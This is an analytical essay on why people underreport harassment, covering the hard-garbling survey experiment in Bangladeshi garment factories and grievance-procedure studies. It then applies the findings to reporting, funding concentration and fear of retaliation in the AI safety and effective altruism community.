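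The military's annual report says there was enough evidence for disciplinary action in 65 percent of cases and gives the number of such cases as 1,321, but these figures do not seem to match. The 65 percent appears to include another 899 cases in which the evidence supported action only for something other than sexual assault, such as adultery or a false official statement. Without them, the share would be about 39 percent.

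The average investigation took 4.9 months, a long time for the target and the accused to wait in a small unit. Both would benefit if investigations were faster, if the accused were told the allegations in enough detail to answer them, and if each side received a written reason for the outcome. Fairness to the accused can also increase reporting, because people may be less willing to report a colleague to a process they believe punishes the innocent.

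### What followed when firms adopted grievance procedures

A complaint that leads to a poor outcome can leave the target of the misconduct worse off than staying silent would. Ryan reported an assault by a media executive to the executive's employer. By her account, human resources staff asked whether she might have seemed to be flirting, told the executive to read part of a manual, and then asked her whether he could phone her to end the matter. This is one side of one case, but it would count as a success if success were measured by the reporting rate.

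In *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev followed 805 US firms from 1971 to 2002 to see what happened after firms introduced formal procedures. They could not observe harassment directly, so they measured the share of managers who were women. Women often leave their jobs after harassment, so if a procedure reduced harassment or dealt with it well, more women should have stayed and reached management.

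Dobbin and Kalev found that the share of women in management fell after new grievance procedures were introduced. They attribute this to retaliation and unsatisfactory outcomes, which earlier surveys had found to be common among people who complained. A woman who uses a new procedure, gets no remedy and loses her colleagues' goodwill may leave sooner than she would have without it.

Procedures worked better at firms where more managers were women, perhaps because women were more likely to believe complaints. Training that taught managers to notice problems and step in was followed by an increase in women managers, while training that told all employees which behaviour was forbidden was followed by a decrease. Dobbin and Kalev attribute the decrease to a backlash from men who felt under suspicion.

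These results do not prove that grievance procedures harm women. A firm may introduce one because harassment has worsened or because someone has sued it, and women might then have left anyway. Dobbin and Kalev compared each firm with itself over time and adjusted for many other changes, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it. Their data also end in 2002, before most firms had online reporting systems and long before #MeToo. The share of women in management is an indirect measure, and it misses women in junior jobs, who often have the least protection.

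Even so, the study gives serious reason to think that a new complaints channel could do harm. An organisation that opens one could compare complainants' later pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues, as NSF could do with rehiring. It could also ask complainants and the people they accused whether they got a fair hearing. If complainants leave much more often than their colleagues, encouraging more complaints could do more harm than good until the organisation finds out why.

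## A survey experiment that gave factory workers deniability

Some people hide harassment even in a confidential survey, so surveys can undercount it too. In a 2017 survey of 1,500 garment workers in Bangladesh, 20 percent said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1 percent said they had experienced it. Several people can witness the same incident, so some gap is expected, but a gap this large suggests that many targets did not disclose their own harassment.

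In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested whether workers would disclose more if no record could prove what they had answered. They surveyed employees of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer whose senior managers worried that they knew about only a fraction of the mistreatment in its factories. Boudreau and colleagues call a worker's "yes" a report, but it is closer to disclosure than to a formal report because no single answer could start an investigation.

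### The interviews and the three treatments

Interviewers from an institute at BRAC University in Bangladesh phoned workers at two of the company's plants outside working hours. They tried to recruit 3,578 people from 112 production teams and interviewed 2,245 of them (63 percent). Most of the others did not answer or had switched off their phones. The researchers later dropped 101 interviews because one interviewer had not followed the recording procedure, and one more because the worker was under 18. About 81 percent of respondents were women, and 93 percent of managers at the two plants were men.

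The interviewer read out three lists of actions, covering threats, physical harassment (such as slapping or tripping) and sexual harassment (from sexual remarks to forced sexual favours). For each list, the interviewer asked whether the worker's line supervisor had done any of the actions in the past year against the worker's will. Workers gave one answer per list, without saying which action they had experienced.

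The researchers randomly assigned workers, within each team and sex where numbers allowed, to nine combinations of three treatments:

- **Hard garbling.** The software recorded every "yes" as "yes", but also recorded about a fifth of the "no" answers as "yes". Interviewers explained this before asking the questions.
- **Rapport-building.** The interviewer chatted with the worker about family and hobbies before the sensitive questions, in a shorter or a longer version.
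- **No team identifiers.** The interviewer did not ask for the worker's production line or the supervisor's name.

Workers in the comparison group answered direct questions, had no extra conversation, and named their team and supervisor. Everyone was promised confidentiality. Under hard garbling the interviewer still heard the true answer, so the method protected workers if the records leaked, but not if the interviewer repeated what they said.

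### How many more workers said yes

The estimates for hard garbling below exclude the answers that the software changed. All effects are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Hard garbling | Rapport-building | No team identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | +4.5 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | +4.4 | −0.9 | +2.8 |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | +4.8 | +1.9 | +0.5 |

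Hard garbling raised reports of threats by 45 percent, of physical harassment by 290 percent and of sexual harassment by 271 percent. The other two treatments had no statistically significant effect, though the effect of leaving out team identifiers on reports of physical harassment was close to significant.

The percentage increases are so large partly because few people in the comparison group said yes. The published rates imply that about six of roughly 393 people reported physical harassment and seven reported sexual harassment. If nine had reported physical harassment, the same increase of 4.4 percentage points would be about 190 percent. Across everyone who answered direct questions, including those who got the other treatments, 1.9 percent reported physical harassment, compared with 5.7 percent under hard garbling, so "about three times as many" is a safer summary than "290 percent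 more".

Boudreau and colleagues calculated the margins of error differently than they had planned, for a defensible statistical reason. Their method gives a range of about 2.5 to 7 points for the effect on sexual harassment. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) used the planned method in a later presentation and got a wider range of 1 to 8.6 points. The effect is still above zero, but its size is quite uncertain.

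The treatments may also work better together. Hard garbling alone had almost no effect on reports of threats, but combining it with a short chat and no team identifiers raised those reports by about 6.5 points. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that garbling works only if workers trust the interviewers to keep their promises. The evidence that the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects is statistically clear only for threats.

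Newer versions of the paper have not changed the main result. A conference abstract by Gonzalez-Torres, Boudreau and colleagues (2025) gives the same three percentages. By January 2026 the *Review of Economic Studies* had asked for a revision, according to Boudreau's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026).

### Larger effects among men

Hard garbling raised men's reports of threats by 12.2 percentage points and women's by 2.7. For sexual harassment the increases were 9.2 and 3.7 points, and for physical harassment 6.0 and 4.1. The difference between men and women was statistically significant only for threats, and in the 2024 presentation that difference no longer met the usual 5 percent standard. The comparison group seems to have included only about 68 men, one of whom reported sexual harassment, so it is unclear how much the effect differs by sex.

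Some men may have used the deniability to make false accusations, since men are much more likely than women to become supervisors and might gain from discrediting one. Factories informally expect supervisors to have at least eight years of schooling, so such false accusations should come mostly from men who meet that standard. Boudreau and colleagues found no consistent difference between more and less educated men.

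Rapport-building seemed to increase women's reports of sexual harassment and reduce men's, though neither change was statistically significant. All the interviewers were women, and some men may have been suspicious of small talk with a woman they didn't know.

### What the company would have learned from complaints

When people hide harassment from a survey, the reporting rate can look too high. Among workers who told an interviewer directly that their supervisor had sexually harassed them, 68 percent said they had also reported it through an internal factory channel. This would be an unusually high reporting rate, but those complainants were only 1.9 percent of all workers who answered direct questions.

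With hard garbling, 7.7 percent of workers disclosed sexual harassment in the survey. If that is the true prevalence, about 24 percent of sexually harassed workers told the company, rather than 68 percent. For physical harassment, the same calculation lowers the share from 52 to 17 percent. Both calculations assume that workers who hid harassment from the interviewer had not told the company either, which is plausible. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because some harassed workers probably still said no under hard garbling.

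### Why the software has to do the randomising

In randomised response, an older method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, respondents do the randomising themselves. In one version, a worker privately rolls a die, says "yes" if it shows one or two, and otherwise answers truthfully. A "yes" might therefore mean only that the worker rolled a one or two.

This works only if people who have nothing to report follow the instruction to say "yes". Suppose that supervisors have harassed 10 of 100 workers. If everyone follows the rules, those 10 say yes, and so do about 30 of the other 90, so only a quarter of the "yes" answers come from targets. But a worker who was not harassed gains nothing by saying yes and may fear trouble for it. If 20 of the 30 say no, half of the remaining "yes" answers come from targets. If all 30 say no, every "yes" comes from a target and the protection is gone. Targets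 who expect this will say no as well.

Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, show that in theory randomised response is no better than asking directly when people fear retaliation. In their laboratory experiments, people did not behave exactly as the theory predicts at first, but came to do so when they could learn from other people's results. Staff have that opportunity when their organisation repeats the same survey every year.

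Hard garbling avoids the problem because respondents cannot undo it. Even if every worker says no, the software still records some "yes" answers. The researchers also know how many answers the software changed, which they need to estimate the true share. However, workers have to trust the people who run the software, whereas they can see a die for themselves. Boudreau and colleagues accept that randomised response may be better for a single survey by an organisation that respondents have no reason to trust.

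### Estimating the true share

Let h be the share of workers who answer "yes", g the share of "no" answers that the software changes, and r the share of "yes" answers in the records. The records contain all the real "yes" answers plus a fraction g of the rest, so

r = h + g(1 − h)

Solving for h gives

h = (r − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose the software changes 20 percent of "no" answers to "yes" (g = 0.20), and 26 percent of the recorded answers are "yes" (r = 0.26). The share of workers who actually answered "yes" is then h = 0.06 / 0.80 = 0.075, or 7.5 percent. Out of 1,000 workers, 75 say yes and 925 say no, and the software changes 185 of the 925. The records therefore show 260 "yes" answers, of which 75 (about 29 percent) are real complaints. The estimate for sexual harassment in the factories was similar, at 7.7 percent.

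A higher g protects workers better but makes the estimate less precise. The table keeps h at 7.5 percent and assumes that 1,000 workers are sampled at random and that the software changes each "no" independently.

| Share of "no" answers changed | Recorded "yes" answers | Share of those that are real | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | 100% | 0.8 points |
| 1% | 8.4% | 89% | 0.9 points |
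| 20% | 26% | 29% | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 54% | 14% | 3.2 points |

The formula recovers the share of workers willing to say yes, not the share whom supervisors harassed. It also cannot correct for false accusations, which Boudreau and colleagues assume are negligible because so few workers said yes to direct questions and the stigma is strong.

### Small groups

The formula is unreliable for a single team. Suppose ten people answer, none of them says yes, and g = 0.20. Chance alone produces two recorded "yes" answers on average. There is a 12 percent chance of four or more, which would make a team with no complaints look troubled, and a 38 percent chance of one or none, which would make the formula give a negative share of complainants.

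Researchers can reduce this noise by setting the number of forced answers in advance. If the software picks exactly two of the ten people and records "yes" for them whatever they say, a team with no complaints always has two "yes" answers, and a third means that at least one person complained. Some uncertainty remains, because the software may pick someone who would have said yes anyway. In the experiment, Boudreau and colleagues listed workers by team and sex and forced two of every ten consecutive answers. Few teams divided evenly into tens, so the researchers also counted the forced answers in each team.

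Forcing a fixed number of answers to "yes" protects workers less if the records leak. A supervisor who knows that the software forced exactly two answers can infer from five "yes" records that at least three of those five people complained. If the software had changed each "no" independently, it could be that none of the five had complained. Boudreau and colleagues therefore prefer independent changes where leaks or retaliation are an especially serious concern.

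Fixing the number of forced answers helps a person who is the only one in her team to complain. If the software changes each answer independently, there is a 13 percent chance that it changes none of her nine colleagues' answers and hers is the only recorded "yes". If it always forces two answers to "yes", at least one colleague is recorded as a "yes" too.

### Deniability or reassurance

The interviewers told workers in the hard-garbling group that the system made it "safe to report an issue" and that their answers were fully protected. The script for direct questions did not include these phrases, so some of the increase may have come from reassurance rather than deniability.

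Boudreau and colleagues checked whether the script had simply made workers more trusting. Straight after the harassment questions, interviewers asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. If the script had made workers more trusting, the hard-garbling group should have said yes more often than the others, but its answers were almost the same. The check is useful but not conclusive, because obstructing leave is less embarrassing to talk about than sexual harassment, so workers may not have needed reassurance to report it.

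Confusion explains little of the result. About 9 percent of workers in the hard-garbling group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted those workers' answers as "no", the increases shrank to between 3.5 and 4 points but remained statistically significant.

A larger follow-up study should separate the two explanations better. In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) planned to interview 5,377 workers. They would give workers more similar assurances and compare garbling rates of 1 percent and 20 percent. If workers value the degree of protection, more should say yes at 20 percent. A similar result at both rates would be harder to interpret, since workers might value any deniability, or might not think in terms of probabilities. To test whether garbling leads people to say yes falsely,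 the researchers also planned to ask about fatal accidents at the factory and check the answers against newspaper reports. They had already replicated the main effect in a community survey and a pilot study.

If deniability does explain the increase, fear kept many workers silent under direct questioning. Hard garbling lowers q, the chance of retaliation in the reporting rule, and more workers said yes under it even though they had almost no prospect of action against their own supervisors. But answering a question on the phone takes little effort, and people may still consider a formal complaint futile.

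### How isolated the targets were

Boudreau and colleagues used the garbled answers to estimate how many people in each team had experienced harassment. They could include only workers who had named their team.

| Type of harassment | Teams with at least one target | Chance of a second target, given one |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 72% | 17% |
| Physical harassment | 25% | 14% |
| Sexual harassment | 40% | 8% |

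The researchers conclude that harassment was widespread and that its targets were isolated, so the company could not solve the problem by dismissing a few supervisors. In the 2025 abstract, they make the stronger claim that "most managers partake". That fits the figure for threats but not those for physical or sexual harassment. But teams typically had two supervisors, and if only one was responsible in each affected team, about 36 percent of supervisors had threatened someone.

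The 8 percent figure has a standard error of 5.6 points, so the true value could be close to zero or nearly 20 percent. A bigger problem is that these estimates use about seven workers per team, out of an average of 53, so the 8 percent is the chance of finding a second target among those seven, not in the whole team.

The survey's results suggest that many teams had several targets of sexual harassment. If every team of 53 had just one target, a random sample of seven workers would include that person 13 percent of the time, but the researchers found a target in 40 percent of teams. At a prevalence of 7.7 percent, a team of 53 would have about four targets on average. Most targets probably had a colleague in the same position, though they may have felt isolated because none of them could know what the others had experienced.

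### Rules that require several complainants

Some organisations hesitate to act until several people accuse the same person, because it is hard to judge one person's word against another's. Boudreau and colleagues argue that waiting for several accusers would miss most cases if targets are isolated. It would miss many even if they are not, because few targets complain.

The arithmetic is the same as for matching escrows. If a supervisor has harassed four people and each independently has a 24 percent chance of complaining, a rule requiring two complainants would prevent action in more than 60 percent of cases where somebody complained. Boudreau and two colleagues are testing an escrow in Bangladeshi factories.

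It would be better to let a single complaint start an inquiry without treating it as proof. Investigators can look for messages, sudden changes in someone's duties, or people the target told at the time. That way, an offender's only target would still get a hearing.

### A measure of the problem, not evidence against a person

Hard garbling alone cannot establish a case against anyone. In the example with 260 recorded "yes" answers, 185 came from people who had said no, and nobody looking at the records could tell which. Even a real "yes" is an untested allegation. The researchers suggest mild responses to garbled reports, such as sending a supervisor to a training course or reviewing the supervisor's work more thoroughly. Dismissal would be unjustified, and using the records to decide promotions would give ambitious workers a reason to lie.

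The method can also harm people who did not complain. A supervisor who obtains the records and does not understand garbling might punish someone whose answer the software had changed from "no" to "yes". Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that garbling lowered workers' wellbeing two weeks later, but no records had leaked. Over time, supervisors could also respond to the deniability by threatening harsher retaliation.

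Garment work differs from professional work in ways that affect the results and the method. The respondents were 27 years old on average, had fewer than seven years of schooling and mostly worked in large teams. The questions covered only harassment by supervisors. Researchers in a small field may understand the statistics better but may be more suspicious of whoever runs the software. A laboratory of five people is also too small for a useful estimate.

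A small field could still use the method to measure harassment across all its laboratories together. If all 120 people in a field take part and nine say "yes", the true share is 7.5 percent. When the software gives each "no" a separate one-in-five chance of being changed to "yes", the estimate has a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. Setting exactly 24 of the 120 answers to "yes", chosen at random whatever the person said, reduces this to 1.2 points. That is precise enough to show whether harassment is rare or common in the field, but not to compare one laboratory with another.

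## How far the findings apply to the AI safety ecosystem

The AI safety ecosystem consists of the nonprofits, research groups, grantees and funders that work to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Many people in it have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Nobody seems to have published a survey of how much misconduct happens in AI safety or how often people report it. We can still compare the field's structure with that of the settings researchers have studied, and look at what some people in the field have said about staying silent.

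In 2025 the AI safety field had roughly 100 organisations and about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, not counting many academics who work on AI safety outside these organisations. About three-quarters of the organisations had ten or fewer people working on AI safety. The field has probably grown since, but it is still small enough for a reputation to follow someone from one employer to the next.

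The overlap of work, housing and friendship is harder to measure. In 2023 TIME described a San Francisco house where EAs, AI researchers and young founders lived together and regularly hosted EA events. One woman told the magazine that EAs in the Bay Area seemed to work together, live together and sleep together. That is one person's impression of one region, and nobody seems to have counted how many people in AI safety live with colleagues.

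### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small funding platform, keeps up to date.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
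| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

The shares are rough, because many of the figures are guesses and some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient's 2025 figure includes $85 million from a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks. Without that fund, its share was 67 percent. The $1 billion for 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks. If the same proportion goes to AI as in 2025, Coefficient's share this year will be about 48 percent.

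Coefficient's share could also turn out higher than 54 percent, since much of the other money for 2026 is only planned or estimated. By November, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants, and Longview had taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. If those two funders gave half as much as expected, Coefficient's share would be 61 percent.

The table leaves out governments, universities and AI companies' own safety teams, so it overstates how much the whole field depends on Coefficient. It is fairly accurate for the nonprofits.

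### Whether new donors are reducing the concentration

Funding seems to be getting less concentrated, though some of the newer sources share a donor with Coefficient. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. BlueDot Impact, which gives small grants to people entering the field, received $25.6 million from Coefficient and took over one of its grant programmes in September. Someone who has fallen out with a member of Coefficient's staff can still apply to these funders, because other people assess the applications. She might worry that the assessors talk to one another, and some of them work for more than one funder. For example, the head of the Transformative AI Fund also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons.

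Some other new funding is more independent. Astralis pools contributions from more than a dozen donors and takes nothing from major AI companies. In September, a German investor committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund.

The largest potential change comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and went public on 19 November 2026. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the shares set aside by the company and its employees for charity were worth about $144 billion four days later. One percent of that would exceed Coefficient's budget for catastrophic risks this year. The seven cofounders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their own shares, but the pledges are not binding and the cofounders have not decided who will receive the money.

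Little of this money can have reached AI safety groups yet. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. There is no sound estimate of how much will eventually go to AI safety rather than to global health, animal welfare or other causes. Coefficient's chief executive said in July that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

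A thousand new donors who all work at Anthropic may also not be fully independent of one another. They share an employer, colleagues and an interest in the same share price. Coefficient and Longview both advise other philanthropists, so some of the new donors will probably follow the same recommendations. A nonprofit worker with a complaint about a senior person at Anthropic could find that the senior person's colleagues fund the nonprofit.

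Shares of total giving also don't show how easily any particular grantee could replace a funder. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) proposes a better test, which is whether anyone else could become a grantee's main funder if the current one left. He thinks that for many of Coefficient's grantees nobody could. Lewars runs a small fund and an advisory firm for donors, and acknowledges a conflict of interest because his business could gain if donors spread their money more widely. The test is still a good one, and nobody seems to have applied it systematically.

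People who need larger grants probably depend more on a single funder. A person who needs $20,000 can ask BlueDot, Manifund, the Transformative AI Fund or any of about 40 people to whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund has given budgets for approving grants. An organisation that needs $20 million a year has very few possible funders. Directors of large nonprofits may therefore depend more on Coefficient than independent researchers do, and have more reason to keep a scandal quiet.

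### What people have said about staying silent

Most of the direct evidence is about EA, which only partly overlaps with AI safety. In TIME's 2023 article, seven women connected to EA alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Many of them spoke anonymously for fear of personal or professional reprisals, and said that a few people and organisations controlled the best jobs. One alleged that an influential man, whose role included steering students towards such jobs, arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview. She said she was expected to stay in his home, and that he made a sexual remark when she arrived.

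Some people described a social penalty for speaking up. The female co-leader of the San Francisco house said other residents turned against her after she took up an allegation against the male co-leader. He denied the allegation and said she was using it to control the house. Another woman said friends began to cut her off after she accused a man of sexual coercion.

TIME interviewed more than 30 people and found others who could corroborate the women's accounts. The article is good evidence that some people were afraid to speak openly, but it can't show how common misconduct or silence was, because a journalist looking for such accounts will mostly hear from people who have them.

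The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that runs conferences and supports local groups, has a community health team that takes complaints. The team replied publicly that it had known of some of the cases and had barred at least two of the men from its events, but had not heard about others. Julia Wise, a member of the team, told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year over seven years. She said it was hard to compare effective altruism with the rest of society because nobody knew exactly who belonged to the movement.

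*Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022) had already summarized all 19 cases from one year, around 2021. The cases range from threats and a past sexual assault to an event speaker who seemed to have exaggerated their accomplishments. In at least three, the person affected limited what the team could do. For example, one did not want the person who had touched them to know about the complaint.

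Wise honors such requests even when a report alarms her, because people would stop confiding in the team if it shared what they said against their wishes, so some reports lead to very little. Confidentiality can also be unfair to the accused. In a composite case Wise describes, the team tells a man he cannot attend conferences but cannot tell him what he is accused of.

The team later wrote in an update, *Community Health & Special Projects*, that an external investigation into its response to reports of sexual misconduct was under way, and that it was considering leaving CEA. It was still part of CEA in September 2024, when Wise, Low and Darnell (2024) introduced themselves in *Contact people for the EA community* as the people to approach and offered a form that people could fill in anonymously.

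### A case inside CEA

*CEA's response to sexual harassment* (2026), by a former member of CEA's events team, gives the most detailed account of a complaint. In November 2024 a colleague wrote a document that described her rape, which had nothing to do with work, and speculated about her mental health. He sent it to human resources, the chief executive and several others. At least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 staff eventually had access to it.

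One recipient told the woman about the document but asked her not to let human resources know. She contacted the community health team, which, as she understood it, tried to step in until CEA said the team should leave the matter to human resources. Nothing happened for nine months, and then she filed a formal complaint.

CEA's outside lawyers concluded that the document was harassment. The man who wrote it kept his job and continued to work from the same office, so she resigned. She also appealed to the board, whose investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under UK law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The man then left, CEA hired an experienced HR manager, and she and CEA reached a settlement that let her speak publicly.

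The chief executive publicly apologised and accepted that CEA had made serious mistakes. He said staff had focused on the document's complaints about a colleague's behaviour and failed to recognise the rest as harmful. The former employee found this hard to believe. She could not tell whether the outcome changed because of the appeal or because she had told the board she would write about it.

She adds that many women in the community have told her about harassment they never reported to the community health team. Researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere, with people disclosing harassment informally but not reporting it. We can't estimate a reporting rate from her account, because she doesn't say how many women told her, and people who have had such experiences are more likely to confide in someone who has written about her own.

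### Whether EA is worse than other communities

At least one person has argued from a low number of complaints that EA may be better than most places. The forum essay *EA sexual harassment* (2026) counts three to six clear cases of sexual misconduct among the 19 that Wise summarised. Dividing by 4,700 to 10,000 community members gives an annual rate of 0.03 to 0.13 percent. Harvard, Stanford and MIT receive disclosures at a rate of about 0.6 to 2 percent a year and open formal investigations at 0.09 to 0.17 percent.

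As the essay argues, a handful of terrible accounts doesn't prove that a community of thousands is unusually bad. The comparison also can't show that EA is unusually good, because a low count of complaints may mean that people aren't reporting misconduct. Many EAs also work for universities or companies with their own complaints offices, so CEA's team would not hear about some incidents.

One commenter on the essay had been to about ten EA conferences. At more than half of them, another attendee had flirted with the commenter or turned a professional meeting personal, which had never happened at about 20 other professional conferences. The commenter reported none of these incidents, mainly because EA events are both social and professional, so the rules were unclear. The other person was usually better established in EA, and the commenter assumed this person knew what was allowed. Each incident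 also seemed minor, a report seemed like too much trouble, and some of the relationships were worth keeping.

Other replies described better experiences. One person working in Washington told the organisers of an AI policy event about being groped, and found the response more helpful than they would have expected anywhere else in the industry. Another person found it easy to report a minor concern to CEA's team.

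Better data may exist. In *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans people in EA*, the community health team said it was gathering survey answers, event feedback and incoming complaints, and was open to finding that things were "really bad" or mostly fine. The project included around 40 interviews in 2023, according to the forum essay, whose author could not find any published results. Publishing the results, even in summary, would be more useful than further argument about the 19 cases.

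### Who has somewhere else to go

People in AI safety differ greatly in how much they could lose by reporting misconduct. A machine learning researcher can often get a well-paid job at an AI company. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, several times as many people as worked in the whole nonprofit AI safety field in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's operating company was recently offering engineers $250,000 to $350,000, which suggests how much nonprofits have to pay to compete for them. If this researcher lost her job in retaliation, she might earn more in her next one.

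Being able to get a job at an AI company protects someone who reports misconduct less than it seems to if she thinks these companies are making the world more dangerous, since she may then be unwilling to work for one. It also protects her less if the person she would be reporting works at one of those companies or is friends with the people who do the hiring.

An operations worker, who might run events or keep the accounts, can also find work elsewhere, because her skills are useful in any sector. But few of those jobs involve AI safety, and AI companies are less likely to compete for her. If she came to the field because she believes in its aims, leaving could be a large loss even if her next job paid the same. If she rents a room from a colleague, she might have to move as well.

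A grantee on a visa may have the most to lose. If her right to stay depends on one organisation, she may have to leave the country and any friends there who could support her when the job ends. GenderSAFE's *D2.2 Needs Assessment Report*, from an EU-funded project on universities and research, includes researchers on mobility schemes among the groups at increased risk of gender-based violence. The project did not study AI safety, so this is only an analogy, but a visa creates the same problem in both fields.

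With the earlier small-field numbers (p = 0.4, B = 10, q = 0.5 and c = 1), pB is 4 for all three. The losses are again invented.

| Person | L | qL + c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher an AI company would hire | 3 | 2.5 | Reports |
| Operations worker | 8 | 5 | Stays silent |
| Grantee on a visa | 14 | 8 | Stays silent |

The operations worker would report if she thought the chance of retaliation was below 0.375, and the grantee only if she thought it was below about 0.21. Reassurance that is enough for the operations worker may therefore not be enough for the grantee.

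The evidence that poor job alternatives discourage reporting comes mainly from the US job market, where workers became more selective about filing complaints as unemployment rose. It probably applies to operations workers and grantees, but it would be a mistake to apply it to everyone in AI safety. A survey that did not ask about job type and visa status would average across people in very different situations.

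### Fear of a funder that may never retaliate

There is direct evidence that some people in EA feared retaliation, but hardly any on how often retaliation happens. Whether people stay silent depends on their fear of it, and grantees can be afraid of a funder even when its staff are scrupulously fair.

Grantmaking makes this fear hard to dispel. Funders reject many good applications, often without much explanation, and Macroscopic does not reply to most proposals at all. If a researcher complains about a friend of a programme officer and is turned down for a grant six months later, neither she nor the colleagues who hear about it can know whether the complaint affected the decision. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" without Coefficient having to threaten anyone.

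Funders sometimes act on what people say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to a researcher because of public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Nothing suggests that he had reported misconduct, and a funder is entitled to decide whom it supports. Other grantees could still conclude that speaking publicly carries a financial risk.

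However, not everyone in the field is afraid to criticise powerful organisations, and people often do so in public. Lewars published his case against relying on Coefficient under his own name. After the former CEA employee published her account, several forum users directly challenged the chief executive's explanation, and many others agreed with them.

But it is much safer to criticise a funder's ideas than to report one of its staff. Someone who criticises an idea can point to public evidence, accuses nobody of wrongdoing, and may gain status in a community that values argument. A person who reports harassment often has only her own account of a private event, and the accused may lose his career if others believe her. Someone might therefore write a long post about Coefficient's strategy and say nothing about a programme officer who groped her. Even in the discussion of CEA's response,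 one critic asked somebody else to post a comment anonymously on their behalf.

### Futility, deference and isolation

The CEA case gives people reason to think a report will achieve nothing, but also some reason to think it will achieve something. The man eventually left and the organisation admitted its mistakes, but this took more than a year and two external reviews, and the complainant lost their job. Someone deciding whether to report could reasonably raise her estimate of p after reading about the case, but she would probably raise her estimate of c by more.

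Most organisations in the field are much smaller than CEA. In a team of six, the director may also be the founder, the line manager and the person who talks to the funder. If a complaint is about the director, there may be nobody else in the organisation with the authority to act on it. Independent grantees have no employer, so they have no human resources department and often no body with a clear duty to investigate. For them, having nowhere obvious to send a complaint may be a bigger problem than expecting it to fail.

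People in the field can complain to employers, CEA's team, local group organisers, the police and, in some cases, employment tribunals, which gives them an advantage over people at a remote research station. However, none of these bodies covers everyone, and having several can leave each unsure whether a case is its responsibility. CEA's team seems to have been unsure in this way when human resources took over the former employee's case.

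Deference to rank may occur even among EAs, who pride themselves on arguing with anyone and whose organisations are usually informal. The former employee describes senior colleagues who were unwilling to disagree with CEA's leaders or lawyers on her behalf, and the commenter at the conferences deferred to people who were better established. These are the impressions of only two people, but they suggest that someone can be irreverent about ideas and still assume that insiders know the rules of conduct better.

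People in AI safety are mostly not physically isolated. In San Francisco or London, they can go home, see a doctor, call a lawyer or make friends outside the field. But someone who has recently moved to a new country, and whose housemates, friends and colleagues are largely the same people, may be socially isolated. Like a worker at an Antarctic station, she could have to eat breakfast with the person she has accused, or with his friends.

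### Loyalty to the mission

People in AI safety may also stay silent to protect the cause. If someone believes that a colleague's research makes a catastrophe less likely, harassment by that colleague can seem minor in comparison, even to the person harassed. Several of the women who spoke to TIME thought that EA's high aims helped to excuse bad behaviour. When one woman wrote online that EA's culture was hostile to women, a commenter replied that her post was "net-negative for solving the problem", and she later took it down.

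CEA's team has felt the same tension. Wise says she tries to balance not obstructing projects when talented people are scarce against not letting people "predictably get away with bad stuff if they're also producing impact". She deserves credit for saying so openly, but a target of misconduct who reads this might still wonder how much an important researcher's work would count in his favour if he were accused.

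Someone with an excellent outside option could still stay silent out of loyalty. Suppose the researcher in the table thinks that a scandal would harm AI safety, and that avoiding this harm is worth 2 to her. Her expected loss from reporting rises from 2.5 to 4.5, which is above her threshold of 4, so she says nothing even though she could still take the job at the AI company.

Loyalty can also lead people to report. The former CEA employee wrote that she appealed partly because she cared about the community and wanted it to improve. A person who believes in the mission may report an abusive director because they think the director is driving away people the field needs. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, so loyalty is a plausible but unproven explanation for some silence.

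### What could work in a field this small

Nobody seems to have tested a reporting structure in AI safety, so the rest of this section is inference from other settings. I think some of these inferences are much better supported than others.

Most organisations in the field are too small to run a confidential system of their own. In a team of six, it is easy to work out who made an anonymous complaint about a remark in Tuesday's meeting. Managers can learn almost nothing about a group that size from garbled survey answers, and matching can't work if an offender's targets are spread over several employers that each run their own system. Suppose a man has harassed three people at three organisations, and each would enter a matching system with probability 0.3. The chance of a match is about 22 percent if the organisations share one system, and zero if each has its own.

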